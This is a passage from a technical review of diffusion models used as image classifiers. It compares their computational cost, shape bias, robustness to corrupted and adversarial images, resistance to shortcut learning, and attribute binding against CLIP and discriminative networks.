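The denoiser wouldn't need a separate pass for each label if most of its layers didn't depend on the label. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a network, called multi-head diffusion, by changing the last layer of a U-Net to output a separate noise prediction for every class. With ten classes and three colour channels, the network outputs 30 channels instead of the usual three. One pass scores all the classes on one noise sample, so the number of passes depends only on the number of samples.

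The multi-head network's new last layer has to be trained and has one output per class, so the list of labels is fixed and users can't type in a new one, as they can with Stable Diffusion. Accuracy is also likely to fall, because the label can no longer guide the earlier layers. When the label is "dog", an ordinary conditional denoiser can look for a dog's ears from the first layer on, but a multi-head network has to build one description of the photo that serves all classes.

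The method still scores each class by its denoising error, which approximates a likelihood. Chen, Dong and colleagues developed it as part of a classifier designed to resist deliberate attacks. It is therefore a reasonable choice for keeping the properties of a diffusion classifier when the labels are few and known in advance.

Autoregressive image generators can reduce some of the computation without changes to the network. The VAR model that Chen, Inouye and Gao tested needs only one pass per label, or 100 passes on ImageNet-100. DiT was three points more accurate there with 25 passes per label, or 2,500 in total. A pass takes a different amount of time in each network, so the 25-fold difference in passes is only a rough guide to the time saved.

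VAR also comes closest to scoring by likelihood, since it needs no lower bound. But its probabilities describe a sequence of codes from coarse to fine rather than the removal of noise, so there is no reason to expect it to share any property that diffusion classifiers get from learning to denoise. The computation still grows with the number of labels.

### Comparing features of generated images

Qi and colleagues do the heavy computation before classifying any test photos. Their Gaussian Diffusion Classifier uses SDXL-turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, to generate 240 images of each class from eight prompt templates. DINOv2 converts each generated image into a list of 1,536 numbers. The average and covariance matrix of a class's lists define a Gaussian distribution for that class.

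To classify a photo, DINOv2 encodes it once, and the classifier computes how probable the encoding is under each class's Gaussian. It then picks the most probable class using Bayes' rule with equal priors. For ImageNet, this takes 0.03 seconds per photo on a V100, after 28 hours of preparation. Li and colleagues' method takes 1,133 seconds per photo on the same GPU, so the Gaussian classifier takes less total time, including preparation, after about 90 photos.

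Accuracy is also high, at 71.4% on ImageNet and 92.3% on Pets, but it depends on the variety of the generated images. With a single prompt template, it fell to 68.5% on ImageNet and from 96.8% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10. Replacing one generated image per class with a real one raised ImageNet accuracy to 76.2%. Better generators also gave higher accuracy, which has not been true of classifiers that use denoising error.

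The "Gaussian" part of the method probably does something different from what its name suggests. With 240 images per class, the covariance matrix can describe variation in at most 239 of 1,536 directions. Qi and colleagues fill in the rest by adding 0.00000001 to the variance in every direction, so a photo that strays even slightly into a direction the generated images don't cover gets an extremely low probability. In effect, the classifier measures how far the photo lies outside the range of variation in each class's generated images. That can work very well for choosing a label, but the output will nearly always be close to 0% or 100%, so the probabilities probably aren't a good measure of confidence.

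Qi and colleagues call their method a diffusion classifier, but its denoiser never processes the test photo. The method applies Bayes' rule using the likelihood of the photo's DINOv2 features under a Gaussian, instead of the likelihood of the photo under the diffusion model. Any robustness to misleading textures would have to come from DINOv2 or the generated images. The results therefore aren't evidence of how well denoising error can classify images, but the method is a much better choice for someone who only wants a fast classifier that needs no labelled photos.

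### Correcting a fast classifier at test time

A diffusion model can also help a discriminative classifier classify photos unlike its training images. Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier's weights as unlabelled test images arrive. Diffusion-TTA, an early method of this kind, blends the label embeddings according to the classifier's probabilities, conditions the denoiser on the result, and updates the classifier to reduce the denoiser's error. Using a single blended condition avoids running the denoiser separately for each label, but the method averages the error over as many as 180 timesteps per image.

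Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation*, propose a method called DUSA that needs only one timestep. It rests on a simple identity. The overall probability of an image is the sum of its probabilities under each label, weighted by how common the labels are. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇ log p(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · ∇ log p(x | y)

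A denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient for the noised image. The best noise prediction without a label is therefore the average of the predictions for each label, weighted by how probable each label is given the image. DUSA puts the fast classifier's probabilities into this average and adjusts the classifier to minimise

‖ε − Σ_y p(y | x₀) · ε̂(x_t, t, y)‖²

As an invented example, suppose the true noise at one position is 0.8, and the denoiser predicts 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". A classifier that gives each label 50% produces a weighted average of 0.65, which is too low. Giving "cat" 80% produces 0.8, so the adjustment raises the classifier's probability for "cat". The real calculation covers every position in the latent at once. The identity holds only for the average noise that could have produced a given noised image, so a single noise sample gives an unreliable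 signal, and the method depends on many small adjustments over many images.

DUSA uses timestep 100 and only six labels per image: the four the classifier rates most likely and two drawn at random from the rest. It needs six denoiser passes, plus six backward passes to update the diffusion model. A lighter version, with seven denoiser passes and one backward pass, was nearly as accurate.

The researchers tested three classifiers on the most heavily corrupted photos in ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with corruptions such as noise, blur or fog. EATA is a method that adapts a classifier without using a diffusion model.

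| Classifier | No adaptation | EATA | Diffusion-TTA | DUSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 60.9% | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.5% | 53.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |

DUSA had the best average in every case, but for ViT-B/16 its lead over EATA was only about two points, which may not justify running a large diffusion model alongside the classifier. For ConvNeXt-L the lead was almost 13 points.

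The method also needs safeguards. In one test, adapting ConvNeXt-L with the diffusion model frozen and the classifier's outputs not rescaled lowered its accuracy on pixelated images from 42.3% to 9.2%. Rescaling the outputs and letting the diffusion model adapt too raised accuracy to 70.4%.

DUSA isn't zero-shot, because both the classifier and the diffusion model learned from ImageNet's labels. The fast classifier still makes the decision, and the diffusion model only influences the classifier's weights rather than scoring labels by likelihood. DUSA's gains on corrupted photos are good evidence that a diffusion model contains useful knowledge about classes, but they don't show that a diffusion classifier would be equally robust.

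### The costs side by side

At Li and colleagues' speed of 10 milliseconds per pass, even the schedule of 6,550 passes takes about a minute per ImageNet photo. In all the methods that take a fraction of a second, another network makes the final decision. The table gives ImageNet accuracy unless it names another dataset, and it lists hardware only where it gives a time. The teams used different models, test images and settings, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

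| Method | Cost per photo | Accuracy | Hardware | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 1 image encoding | 76.8% | – | Similarity of embeddings |
| Staged pruning (Li and colleagues) | 100,000 passes, about 1,000 s | 58.4% | RTX 3090 | Denoising error |
| Staged pruning after a CLIP filter (Li and colleagues) | About 150 s | 60.5% | RTX 3090 | CLIP's shortlist, then denoising error |
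| Paired t-test (Clark and Jaini) | At least 2,000 passes | 84.3% on CIFAR-100 | – | Denoising error |
| Tree search, keeping half (Shanbhag and colleagues) | 980 s, against 1,600 s for all labels | 64.9% | Not stated | Denoising error |
| Short schedule (Liu and colleagues) | 6,550 passes | 57.1% | – | Denoising error |
| Short schedule with downsampling (Liu and colleagues) | 6,550 passes, each 1.57 times as fast | 56.3% | RTX 4090 | Denoising error |
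| Learned noise (Wang and Chen) | 1,000 passes | 29.1%, with 16 labelled images per class | – | Denoising error |
| VAR (Chen, Inouye and Gao) | 100 passes | 83.3% on ImageNet-100 | – | Exact likelihood of image codes |
| Gaussian Diffusion Classifier (Qi and colleagues) | 0.03 s, after 28 hours of preparation | 71.4% | V100 | Likelihood of DINOv2 features |
| DUSA with ConvNeXt-L | 6 passes and 6 backward passes | 66.2% on ImageNet-C | – | The adapted classifier |

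## Are diffusion classifiers more robust to misleading cues and unfamiliar images?

Diffusion classifiers rely on shape more than most discriminative models do, and on one set of very hard photos they did far better than their accuracy on ordinary images would suggest. But this advantage disappears on some other kinds of unfamiliar images, and part of it seems to come from the noise added to images.

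### Shape against texture

When a picture has the outline of a dog and the texture of clocks, people usually label it "dog", while most image classifiers label it "clock". The standard test of this preference has 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, from 16 everyday categories. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture.

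Jaini and colleagues ran this test on Imagen, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Parti. Parti is a Google model that generates a picture as a sequence of codes, much as a language model generates text, without denoising. They also used 16 other datasets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photos, and compared the models' answers with 85,120 decisions made by 90 people in a laboratory. In the table, accuracy covers all 17 datasets, and error consistency measures how much a model's errors overlap with a person's on the same images.

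| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 1 prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

People's shape bias averaged 96% and ranged from 92% to 99% across individuals, so all three generative models fell within the human range. ViT-22B had held the previous record.

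CLIP's shape bias depended heavily on the prompts. Averaging 80 prompts instead of using one lowered it from 80% to 57%, although accuracy rose by 16 points. The image encoder was the same both times, so the text side alone moved shape bias by 23 points. The generative models also used one prompt per class, which makes 80% the fairer comparison. Their lead over CLIP is then 12 to 19 points, whereas the 80-prompt figure would make it 35 to 42. (Jaini and colleagues call this CLIP model a ViT-L/14 in their text and a ViT-B in their appendix, so its size is uncertain.)

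Imagen and CLIP with 80 prompts were equally accurate on the altered images, even though their shape biases were 42 points apart. Jaini and colleagues describe the accuracy of Imagen and Stable Diffusion as close to human level. That is impressive for models not trained to classify, but the two came sixth and tenth on a list of 58, and the best version of ViT-22B reached 84%.

All three generative models were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They also struggled to draw a rotated or upside-down dog, which suggests they had learned little about how objects look from unusual angles. Imagen did badly on high-pass filtered images, which keep only fine detail such as edges. One simple explanation may be that Imagen receives each image at 64×64 pixels, and shrinking an image that far removes much of its fine detail. Stable Diffusion and Parti worked at higher resolutions and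 did better. Jaini and colleagues instead suspect the timestep weights, which favour low noise, but this is hard to follow because fine detail survives best at low noise.

The researchers also tried four ambiguous pictures, including the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. When prompted with a rabbit, the models reconstructed one facing right, and when prompted with a duck, they reconstructed one facing left, as people see them. Four pictures without a score are weak evidence, but a discriminative model offers no such direct way to check how it interprets a picture.

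### Do the models make human mistakes?

Two classifiers can both be right 80% of the time and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures the overlap, corrected for chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of images on which the two are both right or both wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If a model and a person are each right on 80% of images, p_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If p_obs is 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ between two equally accurate classifiers can be read as the share of responses that one copied from the other.

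Imagen's 0.31 was the highest score any model had reached, but the best versions of CLIP and ViT-22B scored 0.28. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the 52 older models in the same benchmark and found that each model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it, although the gap between models and people remained. They did not include Imagen, so it isn't known whether its lead of 0.03 would hold under the same analysis. Also, two classifiers with very different accuracies can't have a high κ, so a model can score low partly because it is much better or much worse than people on some datasets.

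### How far to trust the shape test

Since 2025, several studies have questioned tests that use pictures with conflicting cues. The most basic problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so a model can raise its score just by getting worse at textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one which recognises 80% and 20%.

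The pictures also seem to show shapes more clearly than textures. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in them, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If people often can't identify the texture, they will mostly answer with the shape, whatever their preference. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking category icons, which *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues would draw them towards shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background while leaving the object unchanged raises models' scores.

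*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which tested hybrids of generative and discriminative models, found that the choice between shape and texture varied greatly from one kind of object to another, a difference that averages don't show.

These flaws can't fully explain the gap between 99% for Imagen and 21% for a ResNet-50. The gap shows that Imagen seldom answers with the texture, but not that it perceives shape as people do.

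### How much comes from the noise?

Jaini and colleagues think that training on noised images causes much of the shape bias. Texture consists mostly of fine detail, which noise hides first, so a network that learns to remove noise would come to rely on coarse structure. Across the models they compared, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.59).

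To test the idea directly, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos with random amounts of diffusion-style noise added. Training ran for 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, because the noise makes the task harder.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 datasets | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
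| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Training with noise more than doubled the shape bias of a purely discriminative network but barely changed its accuracy. When the researchers also added noise to the test images, accuracy fell by 14 points. The last row, which shows that second test, is the closer parallel to a diffusion classifier, because a diffusion classifier always adds noise to the test image. In that row, the network follows shape more often, but it recognises fewer images and its mistakes are less like those humans make. Noise can therefore explain a high shape bias, but these results give no reason to think it explains good accuracy on unfamiliar images.

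Noise can't fully explain the shape bias either, because Parti scored 92% without any. Jaini and colleagues also tested CapPa, a pair of models trained to write captions for images, and found them more shape-biased than most discriminative models but less so than the three image generators. CapPa and the generators all learned from text paired with images, which may itself contribute to shape bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of ordinary vision models made them rely markedly more on shape. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the generators' different text encoders may confound their comparison, as may differences in model size, image resolution and training data.

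### Hard photos and effective robustness

DiT learned only from ImageNet's photos, so it avoids most of these confounds. Li and colleagues compared it with discriminative models trained on the same photos, testing them all on three other datasets: ImageNet-A, which contains natural photos that a ResNet-50 gets wrong; ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same labels; and ObjectNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNetV2 |
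|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT at 512×512 | 79.1% | 30.2% | 33.9% | 66.7% |
| DiT at 256×256 | 77.5% | 20.0% | 32.1% | 64.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 20.8% | 39.9% | 69.6% |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9% | 11.9% | 32.1% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 4.7% | 39.1% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 36.4% | 63.2% |

DiT scored 30.2% on ImageNet-A, more than nine points above the best discriminative model, even though that model was more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy make a fairer comparison. ResNet-101, ViT-L/32 and the smaller version of DiT all score about 78% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A ResNet-101 scores 4.7%, ViT-L/32 scores 11.9% and the smaller DiT scores 20.0%.

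*Effective robustness* measures this kind of gap. Earlier researchers tested hundreds of discriminative models and found that accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Effective robustness is a model's actual accuracy on unfamiliar images minus the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to those models. For ImageNet-A, the line bends at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 that the dataset's creators used to choose the photos. DiT's accuracy was 15 to 25 points above the line. Li and colleagues believe no earlier method had achieved a substantial gain of this kind without extra training data.

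DiT showed no such gain on ImageNetV2, and on ObjectNet it was several points behind ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16. Li and colleagues suggest this may be partly because ImageNet-A contains only photos that fooled a ResNet-50, and a generative classifier probably makes different mistakes from a ResNet. Those photos may therefore be less difficult for DiT, in which case its lead on ImageNet-A reflects how they were chosen as well as any general robustness. A fairer test would also include photos chosen because they fool a diffusion classifier.

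Chen, Inouye and Gao repeated the comparison in 2025 with their VAR classifier. VAR also beat the ResNets on ImageNet-A, but it had no noticeable advantage on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or two datasets of drawings and other renderings. On one of those two, ImageNet-Sketch, DiT beat every discriminative model except ViT-L/32. Because neither VAR nor an older generative classifier did as well there, Chen and colleagues attribute DiT's result to training on noise rather than to modelling images. This fits the ResNet-50 experiment, since a sketch has shape but almost no texture.

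### The case that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no reliable connection to it. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, contains very few blond men, so a network trained on it to detect blond hair learns to treat being a man as evidence against blond hair. Its accuracy is high on average but low for blond men.

Li, lead author of the DiT study, has since argued that generative classifiers are less prone to this (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*). According to the paper, once a discriminative classifier can use the shortcut to classify most examples correctly and confidently, the training loss on those examples is almost zero, so it learns almost nothing more from them. It then memorises the few exceptions instead of learning the real feature. A generative model has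 to predict the whole image given the label, and the shortcut isn't enough for that, so it must learn hair colour as well as everything else.

To test this, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a new diffusion model from scratch on each of four image benchmarks and classified by denoising error. For the fifth benchmark, which consists of text, they used a language model that reads the label first and then predicts the comment word by word. The hard test cases differ by benchmark:

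- In Waterbirds, they are birds on the wrong kind of background.
- In CelebA, they are the group with the lowest accuracy, such as blond men.
- In Camelyon17, they are tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.
- In FMoW, they are satellite images from a later period, in the region with the lowest accuracy.
- In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the hard cases are the demographic group with the lowest accuracy.

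The table shows accuracy. The "best discriminative" column gives the highest score from ordinary training or any of three methods designed to counter shortcuts, for example by giving more weight to examples that a first network got wrong.

| Benchmark | Usual cases, ordinary training | Usual cases, generative | Hard cases, best discriminative | Hard cases, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
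| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on the hard cases every time, but its lead was 46 points on Waterbirds and only half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, it gained three points on the worst group but lost almost 11 points overall.

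Several checks support the explanation. On CivilComments, the researchers tracked the gradient, which measures how strongly each example still pushes the network to change. The gradient from the majority group soon vanished in the discriminative network, while in the generative one it stayed about the same for both groups and even rose slightly. Model size did not seem to be the cause, although the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 it was compared with had 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and on the text benchmark the generative model was the smaller one.

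The autoencoder was a more serious concern because it had been trained on outside data. Like Stable Diffusion, these diffusion models worked on the latents it produced. Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with a simple compression method fitted to each training set. Results improved on two of three benchmarks, but on Waterbirds, accuracy on the hard cases fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still almost twice the best discriminative score, though outside data may explain part of the original Waterbirds result, the most striking in the table.

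### When each kind of classifier wins

Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied a problem simple enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

x_core = y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

x_spu = B · y in 90% of cases, and −B · y in the other 10%

x_noise = more than a thousand values of pure noise, unrelated to y

The core feature can separate the classes almost perfectly when σ is 0.15, while the shortcut, x_spu, is correct nine times out of ten. The experiment compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that fits a Gaussian to each class. Both had about the same accuracy on ordinary examples. But LDA was equally accurate whether or not the shortcut was correct, while logistic regression was much less accurate when the shortcut was wrong. LDA put almost no weight on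 the shortcut after 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands.

The weights that LDA would reach with unlimited data show why. Each feature's weight is the difference between its averages in the two classes, divided by its variance within a class. With B = 1, the shortcut's averages differ by 1.6 and its variance is 0.36, which gives a weight of 4.4. The core feature's averages differ by 2 and its variance is 0.0225, which gives a weight of 89. The shortcut's weight is therefore far too small to override the core feature.

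If σ rises to 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to 5.6 and the shortcut's stays at 4.4. LDA would then correctly classify only about 63% of the examples where the shortcut misleads. Li, Kumar and Pathak found the same pattern experimentally, with LDA doing worse than logistic regression on both kinds of example at this setting. A generative classifier gives more weight to features that are more consistent within a class, so it avoids a shortcut only when the real feature is more consistent.

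They then varied the strength of the shortcut and the amount of pure noise, using 32 training examples. With a lot of noise, the discriminative method overfitted and the generative one did better on both ordinary and misleading examples. With little noise, the discriminative method did better on both. With a moderate amount of noise and a strong shortcut, the discriminative method did better on ordinary examples and the generative one on misleading ones. The researchers place Waterbirds and FMoW in the high-noise case, and CelebA and CivilComments in the case with moderate noise and a strong shortcut.

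### What carries over to zero-shot classifiers

These classifiers were all trained on labelled examples of their tasks, so none was zero-shot, and they learned their shortcuts from those examples. Stable Diffusion wasn't trained on CelebA's labels, so it can't have learned from them that blond people are rarely men. Any shortcut it uses must come from associations between web images and their captions.

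The argument about training should still apply to some extent, because Stable Diffusion also has to predict whole images from their captions. But besides learning the right features, a robust classifier must give them enough weight when it scores a label, and the denoising error is a sum over the whole image, including the background. In the toy problem, LDA could measure how reliable each feature was for that task and weight it accordingly. A zero-shot diffusion classifier can't do this because it has no examples from the task.

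If the benefit comes from modelling whole images, it shouldn't depend on denoising either, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) tested RandAR, which generates an image's codes in random order, on CelebA, FMoW and Camelyon17. RandAR did better overall than DiT models trained on the same benchmarks. Generative modelling therefore seems to explain the results on shortcuts, while the results on shape and sketches seem to come mainly from noise, so these may well be two separate effects.

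### The case against

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for text in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, an ICML workshop paper. They object that the toy problem favours LDA, which has an exact solution when the data are Gaussian. Logistic regression is fitted step by step and may end up with a poor solution when examples are few, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training goal with that of the fitting method.

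Kasa and colleagues used a similar toy problem but trained two small neural networks in the same way. The discriminative network, with 17,410 parameters, predicted the label, and the generative network, with 18,440, modelled the features given the label. The discriminative network did consistently better, both overall and on the worst group. When they added more irrelevant features, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only a little. A pair of small transformers showed the same pattern. They explain this by reversing the earlier argument. A generative model has to account for every feature, including the shortcut, so it assigns low probability to examples that lack the shortcut.

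Kasa and colleagues' tests on real text support the same conclusion. They had a language model rewrite film reviews so that positive ones tended to use Gen Z slang and negative ones mock-Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training reviews followed this pattern, a generative classifier built on GPT-2 and BERT, a discriminative model, both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but worst-group accuracy was near zero for the GPT-2 classifier and about 27% for BERT. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, as Kasa and colleagues acknowledge, so the toy experiments are better evidence about the cause.

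Both papers used CivilComments, which makes the disagreement easier to examine:

| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | Li, Kumar and Pathak | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Generative, label before the text | 61.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained to predict the text and then the label | 35.4% | 54.0% |

The figures from Kasa and colleagues are for their large models without pretraining. The two teams disagree about every design, including the one in the last row, which Kasa and colleagues recommend as a compromise and Li, Kumar and Pathak found useless. This suggests that training details matter as much as the choice between a generative and a discriminative classifier.

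One such detail may be how readily the model calls a comment toxic. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had 88.6% overall accuracy but zero worst-group accuracy, as one would expect from a model that calls nearly every comment harmless. Li, Kumar and Pathak chose their models by class-balanced accuracy, which rules out such a model, and their generative classifier had a much lower overall accuracy of 79.8%. Some of its lead on the worst group may come from flagging more comments rather than from ignoring demographic cues.

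The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Li, Kumar and Pathak's diagrams include large regions where the discriminative method does better, and Kasa and colleagues don't claim that generative classifiers always do worse. Kasa and colleagues did not test diffusion models or images. Their results are good reason to reject the idea that generative classifiers inherently avoid shortcuts, but they do not overturn the results on Waterbirds or Camelyon17.

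### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack makes a classifier mislabel an image by changing it slightly, in a way people hardly notice. The attacker typically uses the classifier's gradients to find the most damaging change. Diffusion classifiers might resist such attacks because the changed image still looks much more like its true class than like any other.

In 2023, Chen, Dong and colleagues tested diffusion classifiers against three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, using diffusion models trained on its labels. The first attack could change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the second limited the total size of the change, and the third warped the image slightly. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains a network on attacked images. DiffPure, another defence, uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it.

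| Classifier | No attack | Small change to every value | Limited total change | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against the first attack | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| DiffPure | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' generative classifier | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

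A generative classifier isn't automatically safe from attack, since the one that Zimmermann and colleagues built failed on every attacked image. The plain diffusion classifier did much better, but under the first attack it was only about half as accurate as adversarially trained classifiers. Its advantage is that it resists a wider range of attacks. Adversarial training protects well against the attack used in training but very poorly against warping, which didn't affect the plain diffusion classifier. However, an attack that never succeeds may not be working properly against that kind of model, so the 93.6% accuracy under warping deserves some caution.

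Chen, Dong and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would be 100% accurate on images attacked with small changes. But their ideal model has the lowest possible error on the training and test images together, so it in effect stores every test image with its label and compares the attacked image with them. The result shows that the method has no built-in weakness to small changes, but a real model must recognise images it has never seen.

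Before classifying an image, the Robust Diffusion Classifier changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels to lower the denoising error computed without a label. This makes the image more typical of the training data and tends to undo the attack. An ordinary network with the same step in front of it reached 71.7% accuracy under the first attack, so much of the improvement from 35.9% to 75.7% seems to come from cleaning the image rather than from classifying it by denoising error.

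The faster schedules described earlier may also make diffusion classifiers less robust. When Chen, Dong and colleagues used fewer timesteps, accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, but accuracy under attack fell significantly. Someone who tuned a fast diffusion classifier only on unaltered images would not notice the loss.

### Have the results held up?

Defences against adversarial attacks often look strong until someone designs a better attack. DiffPure's published accuracy under attack was 71.3%, but it fell to 44.5% when Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked it more carefully. Their own method's gradients were far less random than DiffPure's, so attackers get a clear signal. The method's accuracy was 69.5% against an attack using exact gradients and 69.9% against the approximate-gradient attack used for their main results.

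However, that comparison was possible only with a single cleaning step, because the exact attack needed too much memory for the full five. The 75.7% comes from the approximate attack. It was also measured on only 512 test images, which gives a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so the lead of about five points over adversarial training is uncertain.

Later work on methods that clean an image before classifying it gives another reason for caution. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) removed the randomness from these defences and found that their accuracy under attack was 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on ImageNet, much lower than their developers had reported. *TARO* (2026) attacked standard cleaning methods with smooth, gradual changes to the image instead of fine-grained ones, and their accuracy fell to 0.0%. These methods use an ordinary classifier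 after cleaning, so the results don't show that diffusion classifiers fail too. But diffusion classifiers seem to rely on coarse structure, so they need to be tested against attacks that change it.

In 2024, Chen, Dong and colleagues proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. This gives a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever method an attacker uses. On CIFAR-10, they certified more than 80% of images against changes of total size 0.25 and more than 70% against 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image, a total of 0.25 moves each colour value by about one step out of 255, and 0.5 by a little over two, so the guarantee covers much less than the 8 steps of the attack in the table.

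To make the approach more practical, *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shrinks the diffusion network and trains it to produce an image that stands for the label. This let the researchers test it on the whole dataset instead of a few hundred images. The paper also adds a classification loss, which moves the method away from scoring labels by likelihood.

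*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), the study closest to zero-shot use, reports that a classifier made from Stable Diffusion resisted strong attacks on CIFAR-10 without extra training, and did better after tuning on labelled images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that CLIP is highly vulnerable to small adversarial changes without an added defence. Resistance to such attacks may be the clearest advantage of a zero-shot diffusion classifier over CLIP, but attacking a diffusion classifier takes so much computation that researchers have probably not tried as hard to break one.

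## Can they tell which attribute belongs to which object?

A picture of a yellow sphere beside a grey cube contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a grey sphere beside a yellow cube. Telling them apart requires attribute binding, which means assigning each property to the right object. CLIP is bad at this, and in 2023 diffusion classifiers looked much better. Larger tests since then have found a smaller advantage that varies with the model, task and picture style.

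### Why CLIP mixes up attributes

CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, so neither encoder has access to the other's input. An embedding could in principle record that the sphere is the yellow object, but CLIP's training rarely requires this. Almost none of the mismatched captions contain the same words in a different arrangement, so detecting a sphere, a cube, yellow and grey is nearly always enough to identify the right caption. Li and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to embeddings that resemble a "bag of concepts".

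Stable Diffusion's text encoder instead supplies a separate list of numbers for each word or part of a word, so the denoiser's cross-attention can link each part of the image to particular words. Training also encourages the model to match attributes to objects, because the word "yellow" helps remove noise only if it changes the prediction for the sphere and not for the cube.

Cross-attention can't fully explain the denoiser's advantage, though. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested about a dozen vision-and-language models, including several in which image and text interact inside the network, and none did much better than chance. Their training may not have required them to match attributes to objects either. If so, the denoiser's advantage would come at least partly from having to reconstruct the picture.

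### Same words, different order

The Winoground benchmark has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The text score is the percentage of examples in which a model chooses the right caption for both images. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that prefers the same caption for both images scores zero. Crowd workers scored 89.5%.

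In 2023, Li and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with two discriminative models. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 is the more informative comparison because it uses the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion.

| What the captions swap | Examples | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 141 | 46.1% | 39.0% | 27.0% |
| Relations | 233 | 29.2% | 26.6% | 25.8% |
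| Both | 26 | 80.8% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| All | 400 | 38.5% | 33.0% | 28.2% |

The overall lead over OpenCLIP is 22 examples out of 400. Each score has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so some of that lead could be due to chance.

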